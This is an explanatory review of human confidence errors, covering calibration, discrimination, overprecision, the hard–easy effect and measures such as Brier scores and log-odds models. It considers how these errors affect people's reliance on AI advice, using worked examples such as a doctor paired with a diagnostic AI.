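# Confidence errors in human judgement and the design of AI assistance

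## What a confidence error is and why it matters when AI gives advice

A confidence error is a mismatch between how sure people are of their judgements and how often those judgements are right. People make one when they feel certain of ten answers but get only seven right, or when they doubt nearly every answer but are nearly always correct. Psychologists have mostly studied these errors under the name overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) note that researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles.

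The same errors matter to anyone who builds AI systems that give advice. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that people increasingly consult AI in forecasting, clinical diagnosis and judicial work. The person is usually free to accept or override a recommendation but seldom knows whether it is right. They judge by how confident they feel in their own answer and, often, by a confidence score shown with the AI's. If they are too confident or not confident enough in their own answer, they may reject good advice or accept bad advice, even from a very accurate AI.

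### The person as an unreliable oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that a machine can query and that, by definition, returns the correct answer to any instance of a given problem in a single step. Machine learning uses the word for something less dependable. In active learning, an algorithm selects the unlabelled examples that would improve it most, and an annotator, often a human, labels them. This annotator is called the "oracle". In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) stated the assumptions behind the name, which are that there is a single oracle, that it is never wrong and always answers, and that it is either free or charges a fixed price. They dropped all of these assumptions and built a method that chooses both which example to ask about and which oracle to consult. Chakraborty, in *Asking the Right Questions to the Right Users*, also assumes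 that annotators make mistakes, and adds that an annotator who is unreliable in general may still be accurate on particular items.

Human annotators make mistakes because of inexperience, distraction, boredom and fatigue, among other reasons. *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning* (2015) proposes asking them for a degree of confidence with each label. This would help a lot if people knew how reliable they were. Because they may not, the system in *Addressing practical challenges in Active Learning via a hybrid query strategy* (2021) collects a confidence level from each annotator but lowers it if the annotator has a low grade of expertise.

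An unreliable oracle, then, gives some wrong answers and also misreports how often it is wrong. A designer can allow for a known error rate, but one that the source misreports is much harder to plan around. The active learning literature is only a partial guide to this problem. According to the survey in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), much of this work simulated imperfect annotators with machine learning models, which may not behave as people do. Evidence about the misreporting comes mainly from psychology and from experiments with real users.

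### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two separate respects in which a person's confidence can be good or bad. It is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) defines a perfectly calibrated judge as one for whom events rated p% likely happen p% of the time. For example, if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

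Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones. Forecasting researchers also call it resolution, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. A person can have either property without the other, as two test-takers show (the cases adapt an example from Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*):

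- Ana gives 75% confidence to every answer and gets 75 of 100 right. Her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is nil.
- Ben gives 100% to every answer he gets right and 60% to every answer he gets wrong. His discrimination is perfect and his calibration is poor, because none of his "60%" answers is right.

Ana's figure is accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. Ben's figures mislead anyone who takes them literally, but a colleague who learned his habit could use them to sort his right answers from his wrong ones without a mistake. Rescaling Ben's figures so that 60% becomes zero would correct them, but rescaling can't help Ana because her identical figures would stay identical. Li and Steyvers make the same point about AI models. Developers can often fix a model's calibration after training, but better discrimination usually requires changes to the architecture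 or training.

Over-extremity is a form of poor calibration in which people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their knowledge warrants. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Before they saw any AI output, almost half of their answers were either at most 10% or at least 90%, but they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly.

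### Overestimation, overplacement, overprecision and underconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean at least three different mistakes. Moore and Healy trace many contradictions in older research to treating these mistakes as one.

Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did. For example, a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz when she got three.

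Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. A driver counts himself among the best in town and is about average.

Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief or estimate is correct. For example, a commuter is sure the trip takes between 40 and 45 minutes, although it often takes an hour. In laboratory studies, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right figure less than half the time.

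Underconfidence, the reverse error, is also common. People routinely rate themselves below the median at juggling or riding a unicycle, but at most half of them can be. In one experiment Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Ignoring ties, the true average across all pairings must be 50%.

These errors do not always occur together. A student can overestimate her score on a hard quiz and still place herself too low in the class. Which error appears depends a lot on how hard the task is.

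AI assistance usually collects only one number from the person, their self-confidence, which is the stated probability that their own answer to the current case is right. Moore and Healy show why this number is ambiguous. If someone is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and is too sure of their answer, they have both overestimated their performance on that item and put too much certainty in a belief, and the two errors cannot be separated using that item alone. Asking people how many cases they got right in a whole batch helps to separate them. Overplacement also matters for advice, because accepting a recommendation involves judging whether the AI is more likely than oneself to be right about the case. However, the classic overplacement studies compare people with other people, so applying their results to comparisons with a machine is an assumption.

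### The usual arrangement, and two ways it fails

In most AI assistance, the person makes an initial judgement, the AI advises, and the person makes the final decision. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version in *Are You Really Sure?*. Participants read a short profile of a person (age, schooling, occupation and so on), predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. They then saw the AI's prediction, with or without its confidence, and gave a final answer.

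In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents graded mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, looked at the AI output and reassessed. They changed the grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so a second look may account for some of that rise. Still, advice can evidently change a person's confidence in an answer without changing the answer.

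Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define the two failures. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong; under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. When one of the two parties is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names roughly as follows:

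| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

When person and AI agree from the start, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the person relied on the AI at all.

Researchers use different denominators when they calculate rates of over-reliance. Ma and colleagues take every case in which the AI was wrong and count the share in which the final answer was also wrong, including cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% figure's denominator seems to include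 cases where the AI was also right and so could not have misled the team, which alone would keep the figure low. The two studies' rates are therefore not comparable.

People's confidence in their own answer strongly affects whether they take an AI's advice. In an exploratory analysis of a visual reasoning task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. This is sensible if their confidence matches their accuracy. When it doesn't, as Ma and colleagues explain, people who are wrong but confident tend to dismiss correct advice (under-reliance), and people who are right but unsure tend to accept incorrect advice (over-reliance). Among their 94 participants, worse calibration correlated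 moderately with both under-reliance (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). These correlations may partly reflect skill, since people who are bad at the task are likely to score badly on all three measures.

### A doctor and an AI

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no diagnostic questions and is right 70% of the time, but always says she is 90% sure. An AI answers the same questions, is right 80% of the time, and always shows 80% confidence. When they disagree, the clinic follows whoever is more confident. That is always the doctor, so the clinic is right in 70% of cases, no more often than it would be without the AI. If it had followed the AI every time, it would have been right in 80%.

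The rule has some support. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had worked separately on a visual task and, for each item, took the more confident person's answer. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. But the members of each pair were almost equally accurate, and Koriat had first put everyone's confidence on a common scale, which removes constant inflation like the doctor's (although the raw ratings gave the same pattern in that experiment). In the clinic, the two parties' accuracy differs by ten points, and the less accurate one reports higher confidence.

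Correcting the doctor's calibration helps, up to a point. If she always says 70%, the clinic's rule is to follow the AI every time, and the clinic reaches 80% accuracy. Her judgement then adds nothing, because she gives the same confidence even on the cases where she knows better. Suppose instead that she has some discrimination, meaning she can partly tell which cases she is likely to get right. She is right 90% of the time on half of her cases and 50% of the time on the other half, so her overall accuracy is still 70%. We assume the AI is right 80% of the time on both halves.

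| Doctor's accuracy | What she says | Whom the rule follows | Clinic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all cases | 90% always | Doctor always | 70% |
| 70% on all cases | 70% always | AI always | 80% |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 95% and 85% | Doctor always | 70% |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 90% and 50% | Doctor on her good half, AI on the rest | 85% |

Only the last doctor makes the pair better than the AI alone. She needs discrimination to have something to contribute, and either she or the system must calibrate her confidence so that the rule can make use of it. The third doctor knows just as much but reports confidence on the wrong scale.

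The same logic holds when the AI's confidence varies from case to case. Li and Steyvers derive the best policy, which is to take the AI's answer only once its chance of being right, given the confidence it shows, exceeds your own. Their derivation assumes a perfectly calibrated person. The original doctor, applying this policy, would keep her own answer until the AI's chance of being right reached 90%, when she should have switched at 70%. She loses accuracy on every case in between. They also find that the problem disappears if the person does no better than chance, since the best policy is then always to defer and the final accuracy is the AI's.

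The doctor is well short of that limit. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, then out of 100 patients both are right about 56, the AI alone about 24, the doctor alone about 14, and neither about 6. Always following the doctor would get about 70 right and always following the AI about 80, while someone who could tell which of them was right would get about 94. In practice the same cases are often hard for both, which reduces the number that only the doctor gets right, possibly to zero. Nobody in the clinic can tell which cases those are when deciding, and the doctor's confidence doesn't help because it is always 90%.

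Handing every case to the AI would therefore give 80% accuracy, and any arrangement that keeps the doctor involved for the sake of accuracy has to do better than that. The design question is how assistance can benefit from the judgement of a person who is right often enough to be worth hearing, but whose stated confidence is a poor guide to when they are right.

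## Measuring how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy

To correct the doctor's 90% to 70%, the clinic in the example has to know that she is right 70% of the time. A single case can't show this, because if she says 90% and is wrong, she may be overconfident or may have met the one case in ten that her figure allows for. Measuring a confidence error therefore takes many cases with known answers and a stated confidence for each.

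### Choosing cases and asking for confidence

The test cases should resemble the ones the person will later judge with the AI's help, with the same mix of easy and hard. If a researcher picks mostly trick questions, nearly everyone will look overconfident, and some psychologists have argued that much of the overconfidence in quiz studies arose this way. Harvey (1997) reviewed that debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains even after researchers correct how they select questions.

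Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers, which limits the choice of test material. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used only images of blood cells that three specialists had classified unanimously. This made the answers dependable but probably made the test easier than real laboratory work, which includes cells that specialists disagree about. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 160 photographs of people whose ages were on record. Participants judged how likely it was that each person was over 21.

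A result from one task may not hold for another. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, gave the same group of people two six-question tests and asked them to estimate their scores. On a reasoning test, the average estimate was 4.4 and the average score was 2.8. On a numeracy test, both averages were 3.3. A hospital that wants to know how confident its radiologists should be about mammograms therefore has to test them on that task.

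For a yes-or-no question, the researcher can ask for the chance that the person's own answer is right (from 50% to 100%) or the chance that "yes" is true (from 0% to 100%). Caplin and colleagues used the second method and converted the replies, so someone who gave a 30% chance of "over 21" counted as 70% confident in "under 21". Their slider had no starting position, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. They also gave no feedback during the test. Feedback can change people's confidence while it is being measured.

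If the answer is a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital, the researcher can ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains it, then work out what percentage of the ranges contain the true answer. The researcher also needs to check how wide the ranges are, because someone who knows nothing about the subject can get 90% right by giving nine ranges that are almost certain to contain the answer and one that is almost certain to miss it.

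### Rewarding honest reports

People may misstate their confidence, for instance to look decisive. Researchers try to prevent this with a scoring rule, which turns each stated probability and its outcome into a score. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. It is proper, meaning that people minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right and says 80%, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she says either 60% or 100%, it is 0.20.

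Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, paid people for predicting which words they would later recall. A prediction of 100% earned 5 cents if correct and lost 5 cents if wrong, a prediction of 50% earned nothing, and the payoff rose in a straight line in between. Under this rule, someone who believes she has a 60% chance of recalling a word expects to earn 0.2 cents by saying 60% and 1 cent by saying 100%. The payments generally raised predictions and produced substantial overconfidence, but they improved discrimination only slightly in one experiment and not at all in the other. The straight-line payoff may explain much of the increase in confidence, but perhaps not all of it, since Bröder and colleagues also cite experiments in which the prospect of winning money raised confidence and the threat of losing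 it lowered confidence somewhat.

Even a proper rule can go wrong when it pays in money, because people who dislike risk can make their winnings steadier by moving their reports towards 50%. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2009) introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gets around this in theory. It pays a fixed prize if the person's error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. The report then affects only the chance of winning, and an honest report gives the best chance whatever the person's attitude to risk. For someone whose true belief is 80%, the chances are:

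| Report | Chance of prize if the answer is right | Chance of prize if it is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Reporting honestly gives the best chance of winning the prize, but only by a little. Someone who is 80% sure but says 70% lowers their overall chance by one percentage point and has a much better chance if their answer turns out to be wrong, which many people find attractive. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by telling students the exact chance of an event and asking them to report it back. When the students could see the payoffs, 41.5% of their reports were false, and the false reports tended towards 50%. When the students knew only that honesty gave them the best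 chance, 21.7% were false, and these no longer tended towards 50%. This is strong evidence that the payoff details caused the bias, because everyone had been told the right answer.

Caplin and colleagues therefore gave few details of the rule. Not paying for accuracy at all may be even better. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that the binarized scoring rule led to larger errors than simply asking people, and took more time and effort. A designer who can't run a prize draw at work probably loses little by asking people for an honest figure and explaining what it is for.

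### Scoring a hundred answers

According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 answers or more. Suppose a person has given exactly 100, using three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20 points |

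A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are correct at each level of stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's curve follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. This person's curve starts on the diagonal at 60% and ends 20 points below it at 100%. When people can state any confidence figure, the analyst has to group similar figures before plotting the curve.

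Net overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.69, so net overconfidence is 0.09. The measure can hide errors that cancel out. Someone who rates half their answers at 60% confidence and half at 100%, and is right on 80% of each half, has a net overconfidence of zero.

Expected calibration error avoids this by averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, and weighting each group by its number of answers. In the example it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.09. This equals net overconfidence only because no group in the example is underconfident. For the person whose errors cancel out, it would be 0.20.

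The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This person's score is 0.222. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and lower is better. The score mixes calibration, discrimination and plain accuracy, but it splits neatly into parts. In a group of answers with stated confidence p and share right q, the average squared gap is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging this over all the groups and rearranging gives:

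Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)². It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower figure is better. Here it is 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.015.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distance between each group's share right and the overall accuracy. It measures discrimination, so higher is better. Here it is 0.4 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.11² = 0.0069.
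- Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139.

Most of this person's Brier score is uncertainty, which doesn't depend on how they use confidence. Comparing two people's Brier scores therefore mostly shows which of them is right more often. The other two parts show how well the person uses confidence. Their sense of which answers are good improves the score by only 0.0069, while exaggeration worsens it by 0.015, so they would have scored better by saying 69% every time. If a system translated their three levels into 60%, 70% and 80%, the score would fall to 0.207.

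The translation can also improve decisions. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time in all three groups, and the final answer comes from whichever of the two, person or AI, has the higher confidence figure. With raw figures, the person overrules the AI on every answer they rate at 80% or 100%, and the pair is right 75% of the time, no better than the AI alone. With translated figures, the person overrules the AI only in the top group, and the pair is right 76.5% of the time. The gain is small because the person's resolution is small.

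Two people with the same calibration and resolution can still differ in how useful their confidence is for a given decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example with two perfectly calibrated judges whose resolution is identical. One says 0% for a sixth of cases, 50% for two-thirds and 100% for the remaining sixth. The other says 21% for half of the cases and 79% for the rest. The first judge is more useful to a clinic that treats every patient whose probability of disease is above 25%. If the threshold is 50%, the second is more useful, because the first judge's most common answer gives the clinic no reason to act either way. A designer should therefore check whether a person's corrected figures separate cases above the decision threshold from those below it.

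### The log-odds model

Grouping answers works poorly when there are few in each group. The linear-in-log-odds model describes the whole calibration curve with two numbers instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The model is:

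true log-odds = alpha × stated log-odds + beta

For a perfectly calibrated person, alpha is 1 and beta is 0. An alpha below 1 means the person's probabilities are too extreme, and an alpha above 1 means they are too close to 50%. If alpha is 0, the stated probabilities carry no information. A positive beta means the person's probabilities are generally too low, and a negative beta means they are generally too high.

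Novices in the white-blood-cell experiment began with an average alpha of about 0.285 and a beta near zero. If we treat beta as exactly zero, a stated 90% has log-odds of 2.197. Multiplying by 0.285 gives 0.626, which converts back to a probability of 65%. By the same calculation, a stated 99% corresponds to about 79%, and novices would have to state more than 99.9% for their figure to correspond to 90%.

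An average alpha is a poor basis for correcting an individual. Among novices, the average was 0.285, and the model's estimate of the standard deviation between participants was 0.31. Some novices needed far less correction than others, so a system that applied the average to everyone would correct many of them badly.

The model can't use stated probabilities of 0% or 100% directly, because their log-odds are infinite. The analyst has to replace them with something like 1% and 99%, and the choice can affect alpha. When alpha is positive, the correction also can't improve a person's discrimination, because it keeps their answers in the same order of confidence.

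### Measuring discrimination

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the Type 2 ROC curve. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of a person's right answers that lie above the cut-off against the share of their wrong answers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

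In the 100-answer example, 69 right and 31 wrong answers make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 936 pairs, and the two tie in 717. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is (936 + 358.5) / 2,139, or about 0.61.

That looks poor, but the area depends heavily on how accurate the person is. On an easy task, most right answers rest on strong evidence and the few mistakes happen when the evidence is weak, so right answers and mistakes feel different. On a hard task, the evidence is usually weak and many right answers are lucky guesses, which feel just like mistakes. Signal detection theory is the standard model of how people use noisy evidence to tell two kinds of thing apart. Under its simplest assumptions, someone whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind their choice would have an area of about 0.66 at 69% accuracy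 and 0.80 at 84%. The 0.61 in the example is therefore closer to the attainable figure than it first appears. A doctor who moved to easier cases would also get a larger area, even if her self-knowledge had not changed.

Meta-d′ is meant to remove this effect. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, describes meta-d′ as the value of d′ that best fits the person's confidence curve. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If someone's d′ is 2 and their meta-d′ is 1.4, their M-ratio is 0.7, and their confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as expected for someone with a d′ of 1.4.

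Researchers disagree about whether the M-ratio removes the influence of task performance. Pournaghdali and colleagues treat it as free of that influence, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports a weak dependence in both simulations and real data. Rahnev tested 17 measures and found none that had every desirable property. Most of them also apply only to tasks with two options. The area under the curve needs only confidence ratings and a record of which answers were right, so a designer can use it when a doctor chooses among a dozen diagnoses. Comparisons are safest between people who judged the same cases with similar accuracy.

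### Errors that the measurement creates

Some apparent confidence errors come from how researchers collect or analyse the answers. Random noise in people's reports is one cause. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data showed either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. They reproduced the pattern with a model in which people's reports are their true judgements plus random error.

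The same answers can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how an analyst groups them. For example, a person judges 100 easy cases, on which she is right 90% of the time, and 100 hard cases, on which she is right 60% of the time. She knows which cases are which and means to state her confidence as 90% or 60% accordingly, but in one case out of five she carelessly enters the wrong figure. If the analyst groups her answers by stated confidence, her "90%" answers are right only 84% of the time and her "60%" answers 66% of the time, so she looks overconfident when she is sure. If the analyst groups them by difficulty, her average confidence is 84% on the easy cases, where she is right 90% of the time, and 66% on the hard ones, where she is right 60% of the time. She then looks underconfident on the easy cases, where she is usually sure. Her net overconfidence is zero under either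 grouping, because her confidence and accuracy both average 75% across all the cases.

Harvey objected that people who explain overconfidence as noise seem to be using "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. A system that receives a "90%" from this person should treat it as 84% whether the reason is bias or carelessness, but a designer needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. Teaching her to be more modest would be a mistake, because her underlying judgement is already correct. Showing her some cases twice reveals how much of the problem is noise. If her two answers to the same case often differ, averaging them or improving the form she fills in will help more than training.

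Small numbers of answers also cause errors, because they exaggerate the differences between people. If everyone in a group is right 69% of the time in the long run and always states 69% confidence, about a third of them will appear over- or underconfident by more than ten points on a 20-question test through luck alone. Even with 100 answers, the standard error is between four and five points, so the net overconfidence of nine points in the example is only about two standard errors from zero. Chance gaps can't cancel out in expected calibration error, so even a perfectly calibrated person who gave the same spread of confidence figures as in the example would show an average error of about 0.04.

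Measuring discrimination takes even more data. Rahnev altered 2% of the confidence ratings people gave to make them slightly less informative, then checked how far each measure fell. The average fall was 0.35 standard deviations of the measure's random variation with 50 answers, and 1.04 with 400. He also found that, for most measures, people's scores on one occasion did not predict their scores on another very well (poor test–retest reliability). A single test is therefore weak evidence that someone is a good or bad judge of their own answers.

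Luck also distorts comparisons between strong and weak performers. An unlucky run lowers a person's score and makes them look overconfident. This problem is part of the dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that the least skilled overestimate themselves most. An analyst can reduce it by using half of the answers to rank people by skill and the other half to measure their confidence errors. Partial pooling also helps when data are scarce. This method, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses for its log-odds model, estimates everyone's calibration together and pulls each person's figures towards the group average. The pull is strongest for people whose own data are least informative, and it weakens as they answer more questions. Binnendyk and Pennycook found that overconfidence scores on a picture-recognition test were more reliable on retesting when they collected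 confidence after each picture as well as an estimate of the total score.

People appear far more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give probabilities. When they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a two-choice question, they are typically right 70 to 80% of the time, but their 90% ranges contain the right figure less than half the time. A designer should therefore measure confidence in the format that the finished system will use. A correction learned from doctors' ranges for length of stay would probably be much too strong for their yes-or-no diagnoses. Paying people for accurate ranges doesn't reliably reduce their overconfidence. Bröder and colleagues describe a study in which people paid this way gave narrower ranges that contained the right figure less often.

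## Which confidence errors to expect, and what causes them

The doctor in the first example was right 70% of the time but always said she was 90% sure. Psychologists have often found gaps of that size on hard questions. On easy ones, people have often been less sure than they should have been. Researchers still argue about how much of this pattern comes from how they choose their questions, and the answer affects what a designer should expect from people at work.

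### Answers that people call certain

Many of the classic studies used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) concentrated on the answers people were certain of, and about 20% of those were wrong. A percentage scale leaves little room between "very sure" and "absolutely sure", so in some experiments people stated odds instead. Odds of 100 to 1 amount to a 99% chance of being right, but people who gave those odds were right only 73% of the time. People were also willing to bet money on the answers they were certain of.

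The early research, reviewed by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips in *Calibration of Probabilities*, usually found overconfidence on general-knowledge questions of moderate or extreme difficulty. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists some exceptions, including weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get regular feedback on their judgements.

A system that treats people's stated confidence as their actual chance of being right will let anyone who says "100%" overrule almost any AI. On questions like these, that would be a mistake whenever the AI had more than about an 80% chance of being right.

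Giving people more information about a case can make them more overconfident. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, including eight practising clinical psychologists, a real man's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes and stated their confidence.

| Instalments read | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
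|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

Guessing would have produced 20%. Accuracy hardly moved, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25. The judges also changed fewer answers each time, about 13 of the 25 after the second instalment and about 8 after the last. This was a single case, and the questions were so hard that nobody did well, so we can't infer much about other work from the size of the gap. Still, anyone designing a screen that shows a clinician more of the patient's record risks making her more confident but no more accurate if the added material doesn't bear on the question.

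### Ranges that are too narrow

When people state a range for an unknown quantity, the range misses the true value too often, for two separate reasons. Soll and Klayman (2004) examined both in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, using questions such as when the first hot-air balloon flight took place.

One fault is inconsistency. Suppose a person's errors follow a normal distribution and her 90% ranges are the right width on average, but half of them are 50% too narrow and the other half are 50% too wide. The narrow ranges contain the true figure 59% of the time and the wide ones 99% of the time. Her overall rate is only 79%, because making a range 50% wider raises its chance of containing the true figure much less than making it 50% narrower reduces it.

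The other fault, which Soll and Klayman consider the main one, is that people's ranges are too narrow given what they know, sometimes only 40% of the necessary width. On the same bell curve, a "90%" range that narrow contains the true figure about 49% of the time, which is close to the rate in laboratory studies.

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) explain why people's ranges are too narrow without assuming vanity. They argue that people judge the examples they remember without bias, but treat a small sample as though it showed the full spread. Suppose a nurse estimates a new patient's hospital stay by remembering four similar patients and giving their shortest and longest stays as her range. If the new patient is like the others, his stay is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the five. It falls outside her range if it is the shortest or the longest, which happens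 two times in five, so her range is right 60% of the time. She would need to remember 19 patients for her range to be right 90% of the time.

People rarely state 90% ranges in daily life, and those asked to do so may misunderstand the task or not try hard. In a discussion of the online essay *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, one contributor objected that most of these studies do not reward people for honest ranges. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, tested overconfidence without asking for ranges. Participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly selected days and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. In some rounds they earned tickets only if their estimate was correct or too high, and in others only if it was correct or too low. A person who knows that her estimates are often ten degrees off should aim well above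 her best guess when low estimates earn nothing.

Participants shifted their estimates in the profitable direction, but by less than their actual knowledge warranted, and the more confident they were, the less they shifted. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, only exaggerated feedback, which made their errors look 2.5 times as large, counteracted this tendency to shift too little. These results are good evidence that overprecision affects what people do and isn't just caused by an unfamiliar question format.

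Professionals make this error too. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) tested students, professional traders and investment bankers, and found overconfidence that real knowledge combined with random error could not explain. Designers should therefore expect people to leave too little margin when they estimate quantities such as the length of a hospital stay, the cost of a repair or the date a project will finish. This is most likely when people have seen only a few comparable cases.

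### The dispute over hard and easy questions

The hard–easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that people's confidence is basically sound and that psychologists had been asking misleading questions.

On one account, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue that separates them, such as which one has a football team in the top league. The person knows roughly, from experience, how often that cue points to the larger city, and reports this as their confidence. Cues work less well on a quiz whose author has picked surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome lies further north. Many people choose New York because its winters are colder, but the answer is Rome, by a small margin. Suppose a cue is right for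 80% of all pairs. On a random sample of pairs, a person who follows it reports 80% confidence and is right about 80% of the time. If half the questions on a quiz are exceptions to the cue, the same person still reports 80% confidence but is right only half the time.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this on German students. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, average confidence was 67% and accuracy was 53%. On questions about pairs from a random sample of large German cities, confidence was 71% and accuracy was 72%. The overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions disappeared when the researchers asked the students how many of the last 50 questions they had got right.

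Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) took the argument further in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. They compared 130 sets of results and found that overconfidence averaged about 9 points where researchers had selected the questions and about 1 point where they had sampled them representatively. They also identified two ways in which the arithmetic alone can produce a hard–easy effect:

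- On a two-choice question, people who are guessing can't report less than 50%, so any slip they make looks like overconfidence. People who know the answer can't report more than 100%, so any slip they make looks like underconfidence.
- An unlucky run of answers not only makes a person look overconfident but also makes the questions look hard. A lucky run makes the person look underconfident and the questions look easy.

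After they controlled for both problems, the effect almost vanished from their own data.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) reported evidence that overconfidence can persist even when questions are sampled fairly. They asked people to compare the states in randomly chosen pairs of American states. When people judged which state had the larger population, their average confidence was 75% and their accuracy 68%. When they judged which had the higher rate of high-school graduation, their confidence was 66% and their accuracy 50%, the same as guessing. Because the pairs were chosen at random, trick questions can't explain the overconfidence. People seem to have had impressions of the states' schools that felt informative but weren't.

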